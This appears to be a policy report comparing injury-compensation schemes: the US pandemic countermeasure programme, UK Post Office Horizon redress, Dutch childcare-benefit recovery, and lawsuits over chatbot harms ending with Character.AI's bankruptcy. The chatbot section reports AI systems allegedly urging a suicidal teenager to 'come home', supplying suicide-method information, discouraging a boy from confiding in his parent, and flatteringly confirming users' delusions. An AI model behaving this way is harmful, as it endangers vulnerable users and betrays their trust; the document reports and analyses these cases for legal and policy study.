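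| Refused: filed too late | 2,673 | 2,633 |
| Refused: proof too weak, or no covered injury | 1,682 | 1,457 |
| Refused: product not covered or not specified | 419 | 264 |

Of the 7,855 claims HRSA refused, 6,173 (79%) failed because records were missing, the claim was late or the product was not covered. HRSA did not decide whether the product had caused the injury in those cases. Reviewers considered that question in 1,831 claims and accepted 149, or 8%.

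If the late claims were as strong as the ones that reviewers assessed, the one-year deadline kept about 220 people from being compensated. Applying the same 8% rate to the claims with missing records adds about 250 more. The second estimate is probably too high, since people with good evidence have more reason to send it in.

Missing records became the main reason for refusal only recently. The Government Accountability Office's December 2024 audit, *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation*, counted 500 refusals for missing records up to June 2024. Over the next two years, HRSA refused about 2,580 more claims for this reason, 58% of all its refusals in that period. HRSA can close a file with missing records after sending a letter and waiting 60 days, while a medical review takes several people's time, so an office trying to clear a backlog will probably get through the incomplete files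 faster.

Some of these claimants had probably given up. Others would have struggled to get records from several hospitals in 60 days. Sweden's drug-injury insurer avoids much of this problem by letting claimants authorise it to collect the records. An AI fund could also require the developer to hand over the conversation logs.

### Four staff and 13,000 claims

The programme received 491 claims in its first decade and none in the 2016 financial year. It had four staff when the pandemic began. GAO found that 13,333 COVID-19 claims had arrived by June 2024, and that HRSA received its first direct appropriation for the programme only in the 2022 financial year. Staff spent 20 to 30 minutes typing in the details of each claim that came by post. The programme decided 91 claims in 2022.

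HRSA then hired 32 people and brought in outside medical reviewers. By June 2024, claims that went through medical review took 24 months on average, and claims that failed the first check took 14. The second-look panels had reversed three of the 392 refusals they had examined.

The programme decided about 4,500 claims between June 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take another three years even with no new claims, so someone vaccinated in 2021 could still be waiting for a decision in 2029.

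### What the winners received

The programme pays medical bills that insurers don't cover, part of a claimant's lost earnings and a death benefit for survivors. It pays nothing for pain and suffering. If the student's insurer paid all but $3,500 of his hospital bill and he missed no work, he would receive $3,500. In the vaccine court he could also ask for up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

HRSA (2025) lists every payment up to April 2025. Of the 30 for COVID-19 vaccines, 25 were for inflammation of the heart, and the median was about $4,200. One person with Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 swine flu vaccine received $30.93. Another with the same illness received nearly $2.3 million, so the rules can lead to large payments for someone with heavy uninsured losses. By June 2026, another 14 people had proved that a product injured them but received nothing, because they had no eligible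 expenses.

By March 2026 the programme had paid a little over $13 million in total, according to KFF, almost half of it in a single award of $5.9 million for a clotting disorder. The total had roughly doubled since June 2024. In August 2024 the programme had 29 staff and 15 contracted reviewers. If each cost $150,000 a year, which is only a guess, it was spending $6.6 million a year to pay out less than $4 million. On that estimate, each dollar of compensation cost about $1.80 to deliver, compared with about four cents in the nuclear workers' scheme, leaving out the cost of estimating doses. Most of the gap arises because few claimants win and those who do receive little, while refused claims also cost money to process.

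### The case for the programme

HRSA was right to refuse some of these claims. HRSA (2026) lists 412 refusals, up to 1 November, for products that the programme does not cover. Of these claims, 255 were for deaths that families blamed on poor care in nursing homes. Others concerned a traffic accident, a heart transplant and a refusal to be vaccinated. Filing is free and requires little more than a form, so a programme that millions had heard about in a frightening year would attract weak claims.

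Serious vaccine injuries were also rare. KFF calculates that the programme found 0.14 eligible claims per million COVID-19 doses, against 1.89 per million doses in the vaccine court. Part of that difference arises because the vaccine court handles many shoulder injury claims, most of which would not be serious enough for this programme. But the rules excluded so many people that the low number of successful claims can't show injuries were rare. By August 2021 US health officials had confirmed about 1,600 cases of myocarditis after mRNA vaccines, and hospitals had admitted nearly all the patients under 30 whose records officials examined in detail. Five years later the programme had accepted only 109 COVID-19 claims of any kind. Many of the patients had little to claim for because they recovered with few bills, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

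The other defence is that immunity sped up supply. The best evidence comes from 1976, when insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine and the companies would not release it until Congress took on the liability. The effect in 2020 is harder to judge, since the government also paid for trials and ordered doses before regulators had approved them. Even if manufacturers needed immunity, that doesn't justify the one-year limit. In 1976 Congress protected them by letting injured people sue the government instead.

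Other compensation schemes for COVID-19 vaccines give people longer. GAO compared five of them.

| Scheme | Time to file |
|---|---|
| United States | 1 year from use |
| Canada | 3 years from vaccination or the reaction |
| Singapore | 3 years from the reaction |
| Switzerland | 5 years from vaccination, or until age 21 |
| COVAX, for 92 poorer countries | Up to 5 years from vaccination |
| Sweden | 10 years from vaccination |

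A short filing deadline is especially harsh for people harmed by a new product. People vaccinated in April 2021 had to file by April 2022, about a year before the programme first paid anyone for a COVID-19 vaccine injury. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, published their review of the evidence on these vaccines' side effects in April 2024, two years after that deadline. An AI fund would have the same problem if its filing period started when a person used the system, because the period would end while researchers were still studying that version's effects.

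### The missing injury table

The PREP Act requires the health secretary to publish tables of presumed injuries for these products when the evidence is strong enough. The table for pandemic flu took effect in September 2015, nearly six years after the swine flu vaccine went into use. HRSA started work on one for COVID-19 in February 2022 and planned to propose it in November 2024, but missed that date.

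In July 2026 HHS put the table back on its regulatory agenda. CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported that the department would formally propose it in November and take comments until January 2027. The agenda entry does not list any injuries. HHS appears not to have published the proposal by early December.

The evidence for a presumption is unusually strong for myocarditis in young men. Among boys aged 16 and 17, officials counted about 106 reported cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine within a week of the dose, when they would have expected one or two. The probability that the vaccine caused a given case is therefore about 98%, compared with 38% to 55% for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine. With an injury table, such patients would not each have to argue that the vaccine caused their illness. A table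 would also help some people who missed the deadline, because the programme's regulations give people another year to file if a new table covers their injury.

The table could also be scientifically unsound. Kennedy once called the COVID-19 vaccine the deadliest ever made. The Act does not require him to consult an advisory committee, though HRSA officials say a table must go through public comment. The health lawyer Richard Hughes warned in Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* that Kennedy might adopt an unsound table and then argue that no court could review it. Hughes also thought a table for these vaccines would help the programme work as Congress intended. The ban on court review was meant to protect quick decisions in an emergency, but it could also protect an unsound table.

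### The bill to move the claims

On 14 July 2026 Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, H.R. 9672. The bill would add COVID-19 vaccines to the vaccine court's table and transfer the pending claims to that court, according to *Rep. Smucker Introduces Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), published by Smucker's office. It would also raise the court's $250,000 cap to $600,000 and the number of special masters from eight to ten. The filing period would increase from three years to five, according to AVAC (2026), a coalition that promotes adult vaccination.

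Claimants would gain a hearing, a lawyer whose fees the fund pays, and an easier standard of proof. But the two extra special masters would not be enough to handle the added cases. About 78% of COVID-19 claims concern vaccines, so roughly 5,300 of the pending ones would move to a court that already has about 3,400 waiting. Each of the ten special masters would have about 870 cases, twice as many as now.

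Smucker's office mentions only pending claims. Unless the bill also reopens old cases, it would not help people HRSA had already refused, and some claimants would get a new hearing only because HRSA was slow to decide their claims.

The House had not voted on the bill by early December 2026, and an earlier version never advanced. KFF also describes a proposal to replace the programme with a fund that would be financed in advance and start automatically when an emergency began. That proposal has not advanced either. It would address the staff shortage that left thousands of people waiting after 2021, but it would not help anyone who missed the deadline unless Congress also changed the deadline.

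## Compensation for harm done by government software: the UK Post Office and Dutch childcare benefits

In Britain and the Netherlands, computer systems helped public bodies accuse thousands of people of stealing or wrongly claiming money. The Post Office's Horizon was an accounting program, and the Dutch tax office used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit. Neither resembled frontier AI, but the victims could not inspect the records that might have cleared them, and many people harmed by AI are in the same position. Both governments later offered flat payments because they could not assess claims quickly enough.

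### A presumption in the computer's favour

Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches. From 1999 they kept their accounts on Horizon, software supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office told subpostmasters to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

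English evidence law made these prosecutions easier to win. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer record to prove that the computer was working properly. As Computer Weekly explains, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended that courts presume this instead. Parliament repealed the section in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the resulting rule as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

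A defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence that Horizon was faulty, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it. Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where Horizon showed a shortfall of about £74,600. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of the system's records before her trial in October 2010. Weeks before the trial, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug that produced false balances in dozens of branches, but the jury never heard about it. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

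The presumption had a sensible purpose, since without it prosecutors might need an expert witness for every till receipt and telephone bill. Misra needed access to the error records, and the old rule might not have saved her, because a Fujitsu employee would probably have testified that Horizon worked.

Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters eventually got that access by suing the Post Office together, though it resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors. Once their expert had the log and thousands of incident records, he could show the court specific faults. In December 2019 the High Court judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The law had not changed, but the subpostmasters now had the contrary evidence that the presumption required. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed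 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems.

Few subpostmasters could have afforded to sue alone, so the group relied on a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but the claimants kept only roughly £20,000 each after paying the funder and the lawyers.

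An AI developer's logs raise the same difficulty. If a court accepts them as accurate and complete, a claimant who remembers a different conversation has little evidence to dispute them. Because the logs might be wrong, the claimant's expert would need both the logs and the developer's records of known faults, as the subpostmasters' expert did.

### Reform of the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. According to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the ministry wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, including AI, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. Horizon would be hard to classify this way because it both recorded each sale and calculated the balance, and a fault in either could produce a false shortfall.

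Critics of the presumption disagree about what should replace it. BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry that the rule was increasingly unfit, while the former lawyer Stephen Mason proposed a code of practice for judges and lawyers that experts would update regularly. Computer Weekly reported both views, along with the Horizon trial judge's view that there was no simple replacement. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* added a reason for urgency, citing the revelation in August 2025 that people in the courts service had covered up a bug in its software that had caused evidence to be lost or overwritten.

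The ministry appears not to have announced a decision by early December 2026, more than 19 months after it stopped taking submissions, so criminal courts still presume that software works. New European Union rules let courts order defendants to disclose evidence in civil claims over defective products.

### Several schemes for one scandal

In May 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of Horizon convictions in a single Act. Ministers accepted the risk of clearing some people who had stolen, because reviewing the cases individually would have taken years.

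The compensation schemes divide claimants by whether a court convicted them and whether they joined the group lawsuit. The figures below come from the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

| Scheme | Who it is for | Fixed sum | Settled / received | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | Subpostmasters with shortfalls who were neither convicted nor in the lawsuit | £75,000 | 12,260 of 14,609 | £1,026 million |
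| Shortfall appeals | People dissatisfied with the shortfall scheme's offer or settlement | None | 26 of 120 | £17 million |
| Group litigation scheme | The 492 members of the lawsuit without convictions | £75,000 | 457 of 486 | £235 million |
| Convictions scheme | People whose convictions Parliament or the courts quashed | £600,000 | 505 of 535 | £387 million, including an earlier scheme |

By late October the total had passed £1.7 billion, according to *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026). The government had also given people with quashed convictions until summer 2027 to apply, and had announced an investigation into software the Post Office used before Horizon.

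The Post Office runs the shortfall scheme, so the organisation that made the false accusations decides what most of the victims receive. It had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and then accepted another 12,192 that arrived late, so five out of six claimants would have got nothing if it had enforced its first deadline. Some late claimants may have applied only because of the generous later offer of £75,000, but others probably did not know earlier that Horizon was to blame, or did not trust the Post Office. The one-year limit in the US programme for pandemic vaccines makes no allowance for people who learn the cause late or distrust the organisation running the scheme. The shortfall scheme closed to new applications on 31 January 2026, according to the Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme*.

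### A fixed sum or an assessment

Claimants can ask for an assessment of their losses or take a fixed sum in final settlement. The government introduced fixed sums because assessment was failing. The retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, concluded that the process was "taking far too long in some instances" and that many complex claims could not be resolved in a reasonable time.

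Between the summer of 2024 and April 2026 the government paid more than £1.5 billion, over six times as much as in all the years before, according to its announcement *Post Office GLO Scheme to close following successful delivery*. The fixed sum contributed to this increase, accounting for about £704 million of the £1,026 million that the shortfall scheme had paid by July 2026. An ITV drama about the scandal in January 2024 also contributed by putting ministers under great pressure.

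Assessment could be very slow. Of the 2,417 people who had applied to the shortfall scheme by March 2021, up to 214 had still not settled more than five years later. The government's monthly figures don't include a count of claimants who died before settling, but newspapers reported in January 2024 that at least 60 subpostmasters had died without seeing justice or compensation. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, calls the process slow and adversarial, and blames both the Post Office's own approach and its lawyers.

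More than 9,300 people in the shortfall scheme took the fixed £75,000, about three-quarters of those who settled. In the group litigation scheme, 158 of 457 (35%) did, and the other 299 received about £700,000 each on average. People who joined a lawsuit had probably lost more to begin with, so the gap does not show that the 9,300 gave up money. But the government paid for legal advice in the group scheme, and until at least July 2025 it refused to pay for shortfall claimants to consult a lawyer before choosing. The Law Gazette reported that Williams called this refusal "indefensible". By then, more than 4,200 shortfall claimants had taken the fixed sum.

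Other claimants have probably received more than they lost. The Post Office has spent about £120 million topping up earlier settlements to £75,000. Since no top-up can exceed £75,000, at least 1,600 people had settled for less than that. The Post Office had probably assessed some of their losses far too low, and £75,000 is probably more than many others lost. Nobody can say how many people are in each group without repeating the assessments.

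Williams proposed ways to keep the speed of the fixed sum without trapping people in a bad choice. In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), he recommended legal advice at the government's expense for every shortfall claimant. The Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* adds that anyone who chose an assessment should be able to switch to the fixed sum within three months of the first offer, which would remove the main risk of asking for an assessment. In the Inquiry's *Recommendations*, he asked the government to consider allowing appeals, with permission from someone independent, by people who had already accepted the fixed sum.

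Independent decisions seem to have helped in the group scheme. In the summer of 2025, more than 85% of claims sent to its independent panel settled after the panel's first decision, according to the government's September 2025 progress report. The panel took under 28 working days on average.

By the end of June 2026 the government and the Post Office had spent £126.1 million on lawyers to run the compensation schemes, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). That is equal to about 8% of the compensation paid, and it excludes the fees of the claimants' own lawyers.

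### What the inquiry found

The first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers compensation and the effect on victims. In it, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. Williams also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. Hyde's figure is at least seven, perhaps because Williams included deaths whose cause he could not determine.

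Williams also took up a proposal from Tim Moloney, a barrister for some of the victims. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Submissions on behalf of core participants and others* describes his idea of a permanent public body to run future compensation schemes. Such a body could have staff and procedures ready before the next scandal, unlike the US pandemic programme in 2020. If it ran an AI fund, it would also keep the company accused of causing the harm from judging the claims.

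Taxpayers have paid for the compensation so far because the government owns the Post Office. In January 2024, Fujitsu acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute. In June 2026, a committee of MPs was still urging it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

### The Dutch risk score and the repayment rule

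The Dutch tax office pays parents a benefit in advance to cover part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to score applications by the risk that they were wrong. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications, but the system didn't show why they had scored highly. Until 2018 one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The national data protection authority later ruled that this was unlawful and discriminatory.

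The model was only one way of choosing whom to check. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud also stopped the benefits of all its customers, sometimes hundreds of families at a time.

The greatest damage came after the check, when parents lost their savings and homes over missing receipts. Officials read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had received €20,000 in a year and could not prove she had paid the last few hundred euros of her own share might have to repay the full amount. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials could also rule out an affordable repayment plan by labelling a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence.

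If the tax office had chosen families at random, it would have checked fewer people of foreign origin, but the repayment rule would still have ruined the families chosen. The score therefore affected who was harmed more than how badly they were harmed. A fund that paid only for harm "caused by AI" would have to separate the parents selected by the model from those selected by an investigator, even though the office then treated both the same way. The Dutch scheme avoids this problem by compensating parents for how the tax office treated them, whether or not a computer was involved.

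### €30,000 for every victim

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published a damning report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government was already compensating some parents, but it assessed each one individually and was slow. On 22 December 2020 it promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. This was meant to cover most families' losses, so that the government could pay them quickly without calculating those losses first. Parents who applied by mid-February 2021 were supposed to get a decision by May. According to the consultancy AEF, which reviewed the operation in mid-2021, a separate organisation ran the payments alongside the full assessments.

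According to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a parent who goes through the full assessment receives the benefit she wrongly lost, 25% of that amount for material damage, and €500 for every half-year that the problem lasted. If the tax office wrongly reclaimed €8,000 and took ten years to admit it, she would get €8,000 for the lost benefit, €2,000 for material damage and €10,000 for the ten years. The minimum would raise this €20,000 total to €30,000. The half-years run until the decision, so delay adds to the assessed amount, whereas under the US radiation scheme delay saves the government money.

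| Dutch recovery operation, 31 December 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Parents paid at least €30,000 | 43,301 |
| Average award after assessment | €40,418 |
| Parents awarded more than €90,000 | 1,864 |

The minimum was high enough for most recognised parents, about 60% of whom were awarded exactly €30,000, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's written answers to the lower house of parliament. In Britain the fixed sum replaces the assessment, but in the Netherlands a quick first test decided who got the money, and a full assessment followed unless the parent declined it. Only 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and stopped there. Few had reason to stop, because only people who completed the full assessment could claim for further damage.

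Officials therefore carried out more than 60,000 full assessments, and about 23,000 of them probably ended in the same €30,000. In its summary of 2021, the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, called the operation more generous but not faster. The British rule avoids this duplicated work, but someone who needs money urgently may sign away a larger claim.

### Too many victims, and too few

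By March 2026, the full assessment had accepted 14,805 parents whom the quick test had missed, a third of all recognised parents. Only 92 parents whom the full assessment had refused were recognised after an objection, so wrong refusals at that stage seem to have been rare.

The ministry may have wrongly recognised many parents as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC cited seven people closely involved in the assessments, who put the number at 20,000 or more. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the real victims waited longer as a result. The ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but replied that nobody could give a reliable number without reassessing every file. It has no plans to do that or to ask for money back.

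If the sources are right, 46% of the recognised parents were not victims. If so, many of the 14,805 late recognitions may have been mistaken, because the full assessment gave parents more room to tell their own story. The minimum payment also raised the stakes of a doubtful yes-or-no decision, since a parent who lost €200 unfairly gets €30,000 while one whom officials treated correctly gets nothing.

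At €30,000 each, 20,000 mistaken payments would cost €600 million. The total would be higher because recognition also gives a family access to further help, including cancelled debts, municipal support and payments to children. This help explains much of the growth in the budget.

| Date | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | €0.5 billion |
| 2021 | about €3 billion |
| Spring 2025 | €11.6 billion |
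| October 2026 | approaching €12 billion |

NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the Dutch government had spent €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, about €158,000 for each recognised parent. Only €1.7 billion of that was direct compensation from the quick test and full assessment. The number of applicants grew from 31,325 in April 2021 to almost 70,000.

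The process was slow despite this spending. Courts ordered the recovery agency to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), which covers 2025, noted how many staff the recovery needed while the ministry also had to run the tax system. An earlier Algemene Rekenkamer report found that the operation was making steady progress but called its handling of additional damage worrying.

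Finding evidence also took time. Parents once had to produce old receipts. In the recovery operation, officials instead search the government's own systems year by year, which is fairer because the tax office kept the files. But in 2025 the agency took an average of 91 days to redact and hand over a file, which could run to more than a thousand pages.

### The second queue

Parents who lost more than the basic compensation covers, for example through illness, can claim for additional damage. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026. In January 2025 a committee led by Van Dam advised the government to reduce the number of routes for these claims to two and to use the same generous standard amounts for both. The cabinet adopted the plan, according to the Tweede Kamer (2026).

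The quicker of the two routes is an online portal, where parents list their losses and can expect an offer in about a month. In the other, parents tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which uses it to work out the damage. This takes three times as long, and some regions have a waiting list. Both routes use the same principles, but four out of five parents choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The government had hoped more would use the portal.

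In September 2026 the foundation was finishing about 300 cases a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. That implies a backlog of around 10,000 cases, which would take until mid-2029 to clear at September's pace. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

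The parents' choice complicates the case for fast, automatic payment. Some may believe that the foundation will award them more. Others, after years in which officials would not listen, may want somebody to hear what happened before deciding how much to pay them. An AI fund that paid from account logs alone would be quick, but it should probably offer a hearing to people who want one.

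## Chatbot injury lawsuits and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

People who blame a chatbot for an injury have no compensation scheme to apply to, so they or their families sue the company that runs the chatbot. The best-known cases concern teenagers who died by suicide after months of conversation with one. The families' lawyers have strong evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but much weaker evidence of what would have happened without those conversations. In January 2026 Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, agreed to settle five of these cases. It filed for bankruptcy nine months later, so people with unpaid claims now have to compete with its other creditors for payment.

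### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, from Orlando, Florida, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and grew attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court. She alleged that they had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent on it, that its characters had held sexual conversations with her son, and that nobody had warned parents.

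Garcia had transcripts in which her son told the character that he was thinking about suicide. In their last exchange, he offered to "come home" to it and it urged him to do so. She also said that his schoolwork and sleep had suffered after he started using the app. The company could have pointed out that a therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder a few months before he died, and that the character had told him in one conversation not to hurt himself. The diagnosis could support either side, because the conditions could have been a separate cause of his death or an early injury from the app.

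The company first argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech, and that an app which delivers words is not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She declined at that stage to treat the output as speech. She allowed Garcia's product liability claims over defects in the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Claims against Google also went ahead, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped to build the underlying model.

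Lawyers in later cases have reason to blame missing safeguards rather than particular sentences the chatbot wrote. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's facts are true, so Conway never weighed the evidence about cause. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, ahead of a trial due that November, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

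### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died the following April. His parents alleged that the chatbot had given him information about suicide methods, offered to help him write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also had figures from OpenAI's own monitoring software, which had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. ChatGPT kept responding to him, and by the family's count it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as he did.

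The flags are mainly evidence of breach, because a company whose software detected the danger will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The flags are weaker evidence that Adam would have lived if the conversations had stopped.

In November 2025 OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, that he had told the chatbot a change in his medication was making him worse, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. It also cited its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. Much of this defence came from Adam's own messages. When people tell chatbots about old illnesses and family troubles, the company can later use what they said to argue that something else was to blame.

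Two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI that month. Four concerned suicides, and the claimants in the other three said that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a breakdown. One was Allan Brooks, a Canadian in his forties with no history of mental illness. He spent about 300 hours in three weeks talking to ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. He gave up the belief after Google's chatbot told him that the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

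When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they likewise check whether the symptoms began with the exposure and faded when it stopped. Brooks may therefore have better evidence of causation than any of the bereaved families, though his loss is smaller.

The estate of Suzanne Adams, who was 83, is in a much weaker position. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Adams was a bystander who had no ChatGPT account of her own. The estate said it had to rely on what Soelberg had posted online because OpenAI had declined to hand over the full conversations. He also had a long history of mental instability, which OpenAI could argue is an obvious alternative cause.

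### What research can say about cause

None of the studies from 2025 and 2026 measures how much chatbots raise the rate of suicide or psychosis. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and using it may have made some of them safer.

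The number of users also rules out presuming causation from use alone. About nine people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 2%, it would cause about 1,440 more deaths a year, but the probability of causation for any one user's suicide would be 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or just under 2%. A fund that paid every family would compensate about 50 families for each death the chatbot had caused.

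*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026), the largest survey on depression, found a stronger association. Among 20,847 people, daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate symptoms. If AI had caused the whole difference, the probability of causation would be at most 23%, too low to win in court. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether AI use had made people depressed or depressed people had turned to AI.

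*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different conversation topics. People who used it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, and no group went without a chatbot. The main result is therefore a correlation, and doesn't establish that heavier use caused these problems.

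Evidence on chatbots and psychosis comes mostly from case reports. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark, led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, often by strengthening delusions. That is probably an undercount, since few doctors ask patients about chatbots, and it doesn't provide a rate for chatbot users that could be compared with the rate for non-users.

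Chatbots can also help users: in a randomised trial of 210 adults, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot built and supervised by clinicians reduced symptoms of depression more than being on a waiting list did. A chatbot that helps users on average could still seriously harm a few of them, and the average result for the whole group would not show that harm.

A presumption of causation would have to depend on more than use of the chatbot. It might apply when the transcript showed that the chatbot had encouraged self-harm or advised secrecy within days of the injury. Even then, the statistical evidence of causation would be uncertain, because people who discuss suicide with a chatbot are already at high risk. The better argument for such a rule is that the company could have ended the conversation and holds the data that might disprove causation.

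Developers could produce much better evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. If researchers could link accounts to hospital records, with proper privacy protection, they could compare admissions between people who had received the update and people who had not yet received it.

### Arbitration clauses and children's deadlines

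A company may argue that a user gave up the right to go to court. Character.AI and OpenAI have used terms that send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge. In September 2025 a Texas mother told a US Senate hearing that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15, and had argued that they capped its liability at $100. The company denied asserting such a cap in her case. Arbitration is usually confidential, so other families usually can't use the evidence from one case.

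Children can generally cancel their contracts, but that doesn't always get them into court. In *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a case about Snapchat, a US appeals court held that the arbitrator should decide whether a girl's age let her escape the arbitration clause. Bereaved parents may have a better argument, since they never accepted the terms. States differ on whether such parents are bound. Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that an arbitration agreement signed by a competent adult binds the family after that person's death, but a 14-year-old is not a competent adult for this purpose.

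Some states give injured children longer to sue than others. California normally allows two years for a personal injury claim but doesn't count the years before the claimant's 18th birthday, so an injured child can usually sue until turning 20. Florida pauses the period for children only in narrow circumstances, for instance when a child has no parent or guardian who could sue. Parents suing over a child's death in California have two years from the death, whatever the child's age. Garcia and the Raines each sued within eight months of their child's death, so their claims were not at risk of being late.

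### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, the part of US law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes that filing and gives figures from the chief executive's sworn statement, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

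The lawsuits worsened Character.AI's financial problems but don't explain them. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal problems.

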